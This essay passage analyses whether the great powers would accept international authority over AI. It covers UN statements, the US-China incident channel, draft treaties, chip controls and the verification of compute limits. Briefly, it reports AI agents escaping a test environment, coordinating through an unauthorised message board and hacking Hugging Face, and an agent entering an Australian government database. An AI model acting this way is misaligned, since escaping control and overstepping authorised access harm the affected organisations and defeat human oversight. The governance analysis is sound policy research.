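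The United States can also do a lot of damage without leaving an organization or having a formal veto in it. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, which decides by majority, were due to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

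### Why these bodies and not others?

The table compares how each body can bind a state that disagrees.

| Body | How it can bind an unwilling member | What protects the member | Permanent members that belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds vote to tighten existing limits | New chemicals need its consent | All five |
| WTO | Ruling stands unless all members reject it | It can accept retaliation instead, or appeal to the empty court | All five |
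| IMF | Weighted majority | It need not borrow; the United States can block major changes | All five |
| European Union | Qualified majority | Unanimity on tax and most foreign policy | France |
| International Criminal Court | The court's own decisions | It can leave, but not escape cases over earlier crimes | France and the United Kingdom |

Treating a policy as a matter of national security can strongly affect whether a state accepts a binding ruling on it. The United States obeyed a World Trade Organization ruling against its steel tariffs in 2003, when it had defended them as help for an industry, but rejected a ruling in 2022 against later steel tariffs that it had justified on security grounds. The WTO's Appellate Body had also stopped working in between, so the security claim may not fully explain the difference. Still, a government that can call almost any policy a security measure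 can take it out of a court's reach, and other members have few ways to contest the label.

Binding decisions also depend on states losing something if they leave or stay out. The ozone treaty cut non-parties off from trade in the chemicals it controlled, and a country that left the EU would lose free access to its market. Such losses discourage states from refusing, but the United Kingdom left the EU anyway. The WHO can't impose a similar penalty, because withholding news of an epidemic from countries outside it would endanger everyone.

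Opt-outs make it easier for governments to accept binding rules. WHO members can reject changes to the International Health Regulations, which cover the reporting of outbreaks. The United States rejected a set of changes in July 2025, and they took effect for most other countries that September. An opt-out lets other states go ahead when one objects, but limits on CFCs would have achieved little if the largest producer had opted out.

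The support of a great power probably matters most for a global body. The United States promoted the ozone treaty and the WTO when it expected to gain from both. It crippled the WTO's court after deciding that the court did it too much harm, although trade rules were no less useful to the other members. This is good evidence that global bodies work only where the great powers agree, but it is not conclusive, because China, the EU and others still settle trade appeals among themselves, and the WHO still has a budget.

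The International Criminal Court is the clearest exception to the pattern. It deals with war, offers members little material benefit and is opposed by three great powers, yet more than 120 states have joined. Many of them probably never expected their own leaders to be tried there. The EU is another kind of exception, because its members gave broad powers to a body in which any of them can be outvoted, even on laws that change daily life. They did so over decades, among neighbours, while the United States protected most of them from attack.

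## What international authority over AI do the leading powers accept or refuse?

No international body has ordered the United States or China to do anything about AI, so nobody can study how well they would comply. The evidence is what the two governments have said and voted for at the UN, and what they have agreed with each other. Speeches are weak evidence because a government can praise a body it expects never to exist, but they do show what each government is willing to refuse in public.

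### The American refusal

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States argued that the UN is the wrong place to manage the technology and that countries should control their own AI policies.

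Kratsios returned to the Council on 23 September 2026 and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he saw worries about losing control of AI as no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not allow anyone to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI. He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

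The United States accepts international talks on AI, and it accepts standards if it has a large part in writing them, but it refuses higher levels of international authority. Under President Biden, it convened a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told officials to use American influence in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and counter China.

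The Trump administration also has no objection in principle to international verification. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios first spoke, Trump promised the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. He offered to use AI to check other countries' biology but did not offer to let them check American AI.

Hooghe and Marks found that organisations with one dominant member delegate less to their staff, and the American position on AI fits that pattern. The United States has the strongest AI companies, so it would lose the most freedom under an international authority. Trump also gave an economic reason, saying that AI is bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not "stifle growth".

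### What China supports, and what it has offered to open

China's public position is nearly the opposite. At the Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and developing countries should have a larger say. He wanted governments to align their rules and technical standards and soon reach broad consensus on a global framework. He also said humans must always have the final decision in military uses of AI (Xinhua). A year earlier, Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, had welcomed the UN's new AI bodies as "important platforms" (Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

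In the same 2026 speech, Fu insisted that each state may choose its own AI technology, products and services. He attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, a complaint aimed at the United States, which he did not name. In December 2024 he had told the Council that China opposed making other countries follow rules written by a few, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, likewise asks states to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI.

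These two demands are compatible only if the UN framework leaves each state free to refuse, which a framework based on "broad consensus" would probably do. A UN text on equal access would also give China an argument against American export controls, which keep the best AI chips from Chinese companies. A right to choose one's supplier would help Chinese companies compete for foreign customers, whom they court with cheap models that anyone can download. In 1946 each superpower proposed a scheme that required more of the other side than of itself, and China's proposals are somewhat similar.

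Fu's speech did not offer foreigners access to a Chinese laboratory, data centre or unreleased model, and China has made no such offer elsewhere in public. The speech did call for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)), but that is a job for national regulators and does not require letting in foreign inspectors. China already regulates its AI companies in more detail than the United States does. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) mentions Chinese rules on algorithms and training data and a requirement to label AI-generated content.

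When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run and test the model without asking permission. But an arms control inspector would want to know what models the company has kept back, how much compute it is using to train the next one, and what the army does with the company's models, none of which outsiders can learn from published weights.

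China has also set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. The organisation shows that China will fund a body that hosts talks under its leadership, but it is weak evidence about whether China would obey a body it did not lead.

### The two UN bodies

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments. It did so without a vote, so the United States did not have to take a recorded position.

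The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review existing research and write an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Their mandate excludes military uses. The panel cannot demand records from a company or enter a laboratory, so it depends on what others publish or choose to share.

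The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. As in the chemical weapons vote of 2018, a majority went ahead over a great power's objection in a body where no state has a veto. But the chemical weapons organisation's members had authorised investigators to name culprits, whereas the Assembly asked its panel to read and summarise research.

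Even that can be useful to governments without AI experts of their own. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those governments now have an account of the incident that comes from neither OpenAI nor a rival state.

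The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They wrote it in their own names, and it commits no government to anything. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, are expected to look for "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the wide membership that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder. Child protection was a recurring theme in the summary. Almost every government can agree on it, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal what their best models can do.

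### Why the Security Council decided nothing

The Security Council could in theory do much more. It could order every state to report serious AI accidents, just as it used Resolution 1540 to order every state to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The UN Security Council has so far only discussed AI. Britain convened its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and the United States the second, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that any agreement on AI would have to be verifiable "because countries may not trust each other", and that the verification technology still needed work (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)).

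The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. French diplomats argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Liberia's ambassador agreed, calling any technology with such effects on war and sovereignty "squarely within the purview of the Council". This matters legally because the Council can use its coercive powers only after it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

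The invited speakers asked for a good deal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.
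- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a narrow agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, a way for states to verify one another's commitments, and notice of incidents that matter for global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents had done.

Most of this amounts to setting standards. Amodei's verification scheme would involve inspection, and his ban and Delangue's mandatory records would need binding rules. None of them asked the Council to punish anyone. The companies also have a commercial interest in common rules, which would apply to their competitors too. Delangue, who urged wider use of open-source tools, runs a business built on them.

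Members did not vote on any of it. France had called a briefing, where speakers present information and governments make statements, and there was no draft resolution. The members' disagreement may explain why nobody wrote one. Kratsios had ruled out global governance. The Russian delegate said that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus (Xinhua). Consensus would give every participating government a formal veto. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards.

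The table places the five permanent members on the levels of authority, going by their public statements up to late September 2026.

| Level | United States | China | Russia | France and the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host talks | Yes, if they don't turn into governance | Yes, mainly at the UN | Yes, between governments and by consensus | Yes |
| Set standards | Yes, but not under UN control | Yes, by aligning national ones | Prefers national controls | Yes, worldwide |
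| Inspect | No offer | No offer | No offer | Want stronger oversight, but have offered no sites |
| Make binding rules | Refuses | Wants a framework by broad consensus | Prefers national rules | France wants common rules at the UN |
| Enforce | Refuses | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |

France and Britain are more ambitious, but they also have fewer leading AI companies that international rules would affect. Positions can also change. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but nineteen months later Miliband told the Council that the technology companies were right to say they could not prevent disaster alone. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so any of the three could hold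 up his global standards there without needing a Security Council veto.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

Two days after the Council meeting, the White House published the results of a summit between Trump and Xi. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

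If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. An early call through such a channel could prevent retaliation. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database in June. The News International reported that Australia had learned of it only months later. A rival might react less calmly than an ally to such a delay.

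But Berkowitz notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In a more specific agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

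The dialogue and the channel belong at the level of authority that covers hosting talks, though they have no independent host. A firm duty to report incidents would be a binding rule, but only the two parties could enforce it. Such a duty might last if both sides feared a misunderstanding more than embarrassment. Outsiders could see whether the two sides met for the dialogue, but could not tell whether either had kept quiet about an incident.

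Biden and Xi had already affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A promise to keep humans in control of weapons is very hard to verify. Suppose one missile battery's software picks a target and an officer has four seconds to object, while a second battery runs the same software with no officer. The two look identical from a satellite, and even an inspector standing beside the launcher could not tell whether a software update would later remove the officer's chance to object. To verify the promise, both armies would have to show each other how they make decisions in combat, which is among the things a military would least want a rival to see. The promise may still be worth making, because each side has its own reasons not to let software start a war and so would probably keep it even without inspectors.

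A series of international summits has also tried to agree on principles for military AI. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that the third was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. At that summit, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that included human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China did not.

### Pressure from other governments and from inside the companies

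Many governments want more international authority over AI than the United States and China have accepted. By the UN's count, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Secretary-General Guterres said the leading countries must share information about new safety risks and asked for a multilateral framework to manage them. Türkiye has called for an international convention. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position.

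However, some of these governments fear the technology, while others fear missing out on it. Pakistan has warned against letting a few countries become gatekeepers, and Fu told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. A body that restricted dangerous models would have to decide who may build them, which would make it a gatekeeper almost by definition. The nuclear treaty met the same resentment, even though it promised states without nuclear weapons civilian technology in return.

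Some of the pressure for international action comes from within the United States. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later, Trump gave his speech about a globalist scheme. The letter shows that some people who build the technology disagree with their government on this. It hasn't visibly changed American policy towards the UN, although the incident channel with China addresses a small part of the same concern.

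### Is the formal veto the obstacle?

No permanent member of the Security Council has vetoed a draft resolution on AI, because nobody has put one to a vote there. The veto may still have had an effect, since expecting one can deter a government from proposing a resolution, and this leaves no voting record. After Kratsios's two speeches, any diplomat would expect the United States to veto a binding resolution on frontier AI, so some government may have considered proposing one and decided against it.

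Without the veto, nine members of the Security Council could order every state to report serious AI incidents. The United States would be legally bound, but American companies would hold most of the relevant facts, and a US government that rejected the order could decline to collect them or pass them on. China could submit reports that nobody could check. The resolution would not reach the laboratories that worried the Council, though it would have some effect on countries willing to comply and would make failing to report look worse.

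The veto also doesn't apply in the General Assembly, where 117 governments outvoted two to appoint the scientific panel. Those governments could have tried to set up something stronger. The veto doesn't prevent a hundred states from signing a treaty that opens their own data centres to inspection, either. They have not done so so far, partly because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier AI. Another reason is probably that they have their own secrets and hopes for the industry.

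The leading powers' unwillingness to accept international authority over AI is therefore the main obstacle at present, and the formal veto is secondary. The veto would matter more if the United States and China ever agreed on rules and then wanted to punish a third country that one of them protected, as happened with Syria's chemical weapons.

The United States explicitly rejects any global framework for AI, though a new president or a serious enough accident could change that. China's position is less clear, because while the United States refuses, China can support a framework and give up almost nothing, much as Britain and France did when they promised restraint with a veto they had stopped using. China would give better evidence of what it would accept if it offered to let foreign inspectors into one large data centre on condition that the United States did the same.

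## How would proposed AI bodies deal with vetoes and sovereignty?

Researchers have proposed many international bodies for AI, but governments have not adopted any with the power to inspect or punish. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey that counted 47 proposals. A proposed body's effect on sovereignty depends more on who could stop it from acting than on what it would do, although people usually sort the proposals by function.

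### A treaty run by two vetoes

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published in November 2025. They want governments to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

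The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under constant monitoring.

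An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body would do the daily work. Each of the two countries could block action at several points:

- The Council makes decisions only by consensus.
- Either member can veto a decision of the technical body.
- A training run that needs approval cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing.
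- A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus. The text makes no exception for a Council member that is itself under suspicion.

Scher and colleagues kept these vetoes mainly because no agreement would work without both countries, and the two would dominate it under any rules. They also wanted to limit each government's autonomy as little as possible, and a council of two can change the rules faster than a larger one. They argue that a consensus rule also makes it hard to relax the limits under short-term pressure.

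A weakness of that last argument is that a consensus rule protects whatever limit is in force, and a fixed limit on computation becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. Either member could therefore restore the looser limit by not approving the change, much as a single permanent member could end the UN mission in Western Sahara.

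Other countries would give up far more than the two Council members would. They would have no vote on amendments, which would take effect for everyone as soon as the Council agreed. If the Council ordered an inspection in Brazil, Brazil would have 24 hours to open the site, and it could face up to 20 such inspections a year. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

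Countries that never joined could not normally buy AI chips or the machines for making them, but they could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad. Any member with credible evidence of a banned project in one of these countries could sabotage or bomb it as a last resort.

The treaty allows for more Council members, since countries such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom might refuse to join without a seat, but each new seat would add a veto. If every member independently agreed to nine proposals in ten, a council of two would pass 81 per cent of them and a council of five would pass 59 per cent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not accept that it is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese sites through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

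### Other ways to decide

An agency modelled on the IAEA would have a board that could find a country in breach by majority vote. If the agency also exempted the United States and China from most inspections, as the IAEA does, it would miss most of the models it was meant to control.

A global compute regime would control chips instead of judging governments. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide chip register, and controls on exports and production. They concede that some of the hardware does not exist in a usable form.

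*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations. The processor's rules could change only if several governments signed the update with their cryptographic keys. If every signature were necessary, each government could veto new rules, and the one most willing to take risks would determine how strict they were. The alternative is to require a large majority. If a change needed 70 of 100 votes, a country would need 31 to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block changes, because the others might otherwise pass rules that slowed down its chips.

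In their design, each update also expires, perhaps after three months, and the chips lock unless the governments renew it. A government could therefore stop the computing by refusing to sign, whereas a Security Council veto usually lets a suspected state carry on. This is dangerous because a government that had secretly removed the restrictions from its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules when the signatories could not agree on new ones.

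*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes using trade restrictions to press countries to regulate AI. An international organisation would check whether each country regulated AI to an agreed standard, and would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would then refuse imports that uncertified countries had made with AI, and could stop selling them AI chips. A government could decline to take part, but its exporters would lose sales. It would be difficult to find out whether AI had helped to design a car or write its software, so a ban on chip sales would probably be easier to apply than a ban on imports.

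A small group of countries could also start without the rest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, in which members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar idea from Haydn Belfield, a "Non-Proliferation Treaty for state-of-the-art AI chips". The founders would choose the voting rule before others joined, so a latecomer could not use a veto to weaken the founding terms.

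| Design | Who decides | How a great power can refuse | What other states can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | Vote no in the Executive Council | Act alone |
| IAEA-style agency | A board, by majority | Keep inspectors out and veto UN sanctions | Publish a finding |
| Rules built into chips | The governments that sign updates | Withhold its signature, or use unrestricted chips | Let its chips' permissions expire |
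| Certification | An international organisation, with each market enforcing the result | Go without a certificate | Restrict trade |
| Founding coalition | The founders | Stay out | Withhold chips and other benefits |

### What would inspectors need to see?

How much sovereignty a state gives up also depends on how much foreigners must see to check its compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the checking into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones.

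Tracking new chips intrudes least on most countries because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building without learning what its owner did with it.

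At a known data centre, inspectors need to tell whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one. They don't always need to read the model or its users' messages to do this. Electricity use and network traffic give some clues. Slow cables between the chips can make large-scale training impractical but still let the chips answer users' questions, at least with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job on other chips to see whether the results match.

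The draft treaty would require more access than this. Before approving a training run, the technical body's staff could examine all the code and data but could not take copies away. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. However, the technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests filtering these reports, because unfiltered ones would reveal much of what the restrictions on inspectors were meant to protect.

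Some of the methods are ready. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras in nuclear plants, and inspectors could put similar ones in data centres. Satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

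Other methods still need work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to gather evidence of how a cluster uses its chips without a processor that both sides trust, but the method does not help find undeclared chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that on-chip controls able to resist a capable government might need another two to five years of development. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the two sides cannot agree on one secure processor, each could supply one for every chip, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished chips. Testing one in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips.

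Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in one count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. They conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Whether such a site matters depends on the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If speed scaled with the number of chips, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours. Two of the other proposals ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would take more than three years to reach. A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows more powerful models.

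A strict limit is also harder on sovereignty, because inspectors have to search more places. According to a 2023 estimate, the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as they do. Inspectors looking for clusters of that size would need access to factories, universities and army bases that had nothing to do with AI.

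### One suspicion under three designs

Suppose that Corvia, an imaginary great power, has a permanent seat on the Security Council and would also have one on the draft treaty's Executive Council. Its rival, Dorland, sees in satellite images a new row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building in Corvia. A building that size rarely needs so much cooling, unless it holds something like 10,000 chips. An engineer who has fled Corvia says that the chips inside are unregistered and are training a banned model. Dorland cannot be sure, because the building might be a cryptocurrency mine.

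| Stage | (a) Agency and Security Council | (b) Draft treaty | (c) Inspection by default and loss of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Dorland goes to the agency | Dorland asks Corvia to explain | Dorland requests an inspection |
| Inspection | Corvia refuses entry | Corvia votes no | It goes ahead, but Corvia can still refuse entry |
| Finding | The board finds a breach | Corvia votes no | Refusing entry counts as a breach |
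| Response | Corvia vetoes sanctions | Dorland acts alone or does nothing | Suppliers stop deliveries |
| Where the procedure stops | At the response | At the inspection | Wherever a supplier fails to act |

Under (a), an agency like the IAEA asks to see the building, and Corvia says it is a military site. The agency's board can still find Corvia in breach for refusing, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea in 1993. It then reports the matter to the Security Council, where Corvia vetoes sanctions. Dorland is left with an official finding that may help it persuade other governments to impose their own sanctions.

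Under (b), Corvia has five days to answer Dorland's questions. 10,000 chips would need less than a quarter of that time to pass the draft treaty's limit. Dorland then asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Corvia votes no, and can also prevent the Council from finding that Corvia broke the treaty.

The draft treaty does give Dorland some leverage. Corvia needs Dorland's approval for its legal training runs above 10²² FLOP and for imports of chip-making machines. Dorland could withhold that approval until Corvia opened the building. If that failed, Dorland could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage to air strikes, without the Council's permission. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence, but the UN Charter allows self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Dorland would also be bombing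 a great power, possibly one with nuclear weapons, based on a single defector's testimony and some photographs. The threat would be much more believable against a weaker country.

Design (c) combines parts of existing treaties and is not a published proposal. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 40-member council vote against it, and neither Corvia nor Dorland may vote. This is close to the rule for chemical weapons inspections. Corvia cannot stop the inspection alone, because 30 other governments would have to vote against it. When the inspectors arrive, however, Corvia refuses to let them in.

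Nobody can force Corvia to admit the inspectors, but refusing them triggers the penalty. After 14 days, the other members stop supplying Corvia with chips, memory and chip-making machines unless 30 of them vote to keep supplying it, so deadlock lets the penalty take effect, as with snapback. The members do not need to prove that Corvia trained anything. Nor would the inspectors have needed to prove it if they had been admitted, because an undeclared cluster would itself break the rules. The 1946 plan likewise made a national uranium mine illegal whatever its owner intended.

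The embargo would work slowly. If a chip lasts four years, Corvia would lose about a quarter of its stock in the first year, and the suspicious building could keep operating throughout. Expiring permissions inside the chips would take effect within months, but they would also let foreigners switch off computers that Corvia's hospitals and banks use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with expired permissions could still do small jobs, though they think this would be technically difficult.

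Design (c) could also do more harm if Dorland were wrong or acting in bad faith. Dorland could demand inspections of one military site after another to learn Corvia's secrets, and Corvia would lose its chips if it refused. It would help to limit the number of requests and penalize abusive ones. It would also help to let Corvia prove its innocence in other ways, such as by having inspectors measure the building's electricity supply from outside.

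Corvia could not use a veto to protect itself after joining design (c), so it would examine the terms much more closely beforehand. It might accept them if it feared Dorland's secret projects more than it valued its own freedom to run one, and otherwise it would stay out. Without a formal veto, a great power has to decide whether to accept the body's authority before it joins, when it may not yet know whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

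### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues against creating a single global AI agency because AI differs from nuclear power. Governments control most nuclear power, which depends on rare materials and secret knowledge, while private companies lead in AI and much of the knowledge is public. Governments also broadly agree on why the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, while experts still disagree about the long-term risks of AI. Nabil would rather see existing UN agencies take on specific problems and offer voluntary rules.

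Defenders of the comparison reply that AI has a physical side too, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, adds that many researchers study nuclear history to learn what fails, and for that purpose the two technologies need not be alike. But the review notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that a finished AI model can be copied, which has no close nuclear equivalent. In the Corvia case, inspectors who entered the building a week late might seize every chip and still leave Corvia with a copy of the model on a disk elsewhere.

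Nabil's point about disagreement is harder to answer, because a country's reasons for keeping an agreement depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals that can either keep an agreement or race. In a simplified version, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. A country that cheats first has a 75 per cent chance of winning if the race does not end in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth

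0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c),

where c is the chance of catastrophe. This is less than 1 only if c is above about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie mention. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, c has to be above 33 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent would cheat in either case, so it would be a poor partner under any voting rule.

### Will control of the chip supply last?

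Any threat to withhold chips weakens as countries learn to make their own. China already produces some notable AI chips domestically, and American export controls give it a strong reason to expand production. If Corvia were China, the embargo in design (c) would have little added effect, because export controls already block most of what it would withhold.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. They also point out that an advanced chip factory is too large and complicated for a government to build easily in secret. Inspectors could therefore still track chips from a Chinese factory if China let them in, but the rest of the world would have lost a way to punish China for refusing.

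Better algorithms may be a bigger problem than new factories. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years and 123 in four. By then, a job that now needs a site satellites can find could be done in one or two shipping containers. Scher and colleagues would slow this down by banning some AI research and interviewing researchers to check compliance. That would extend international control from buildings to what people may study and publish, which for many democracies would be a greater loss than admitting inspectors to a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such bans and acknowledges that this kind of work could also help people evade them.

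### Would a coalition without one leading power only move the race?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A coalition that limited its own AI and left out one of the two leaders might therefore give the lead to a government that had accepted no limits.

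Supporters of coalitions answer that members could withhold chips to slow a country that stays outside. How well this would work depends on which country that is. A coalition without China could add little to existing American export controls. A coalition without the United States might include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which could in principle cut off American companies from processors, memory and chip-making machines. But all three rely on the United States for protection, so they would be unlikely to do it.

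A coalition of a few willing countries could develop inspection methods now by inspecting one another's data centres. They would not have to limit their own AI first, so they would not fall behind in the race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If Washington and Beijing suddenly had a similar change of mind about AI, perhaps after an accident, they would need inspection methods that already worked.

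## Could any body stand above the great powers, and should it?

A great power can stay out of, leave or defy any existing international body. A body that could prevent this would be a world state, with more force than any of its members and a recognised right to use it. Since long before the United Nations existed, philosophers have argued about whether people should want one.

### Hobbes and Kant on a power above states

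Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for a common power in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a government, even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of friends, so nobody is safe and everyone has a reason to strike first. Promises don't help much, because whoever keeps a promise first can't be sure the other side will follow. Hobbes concluded that people should all give up their right to govern themselves to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the peace.

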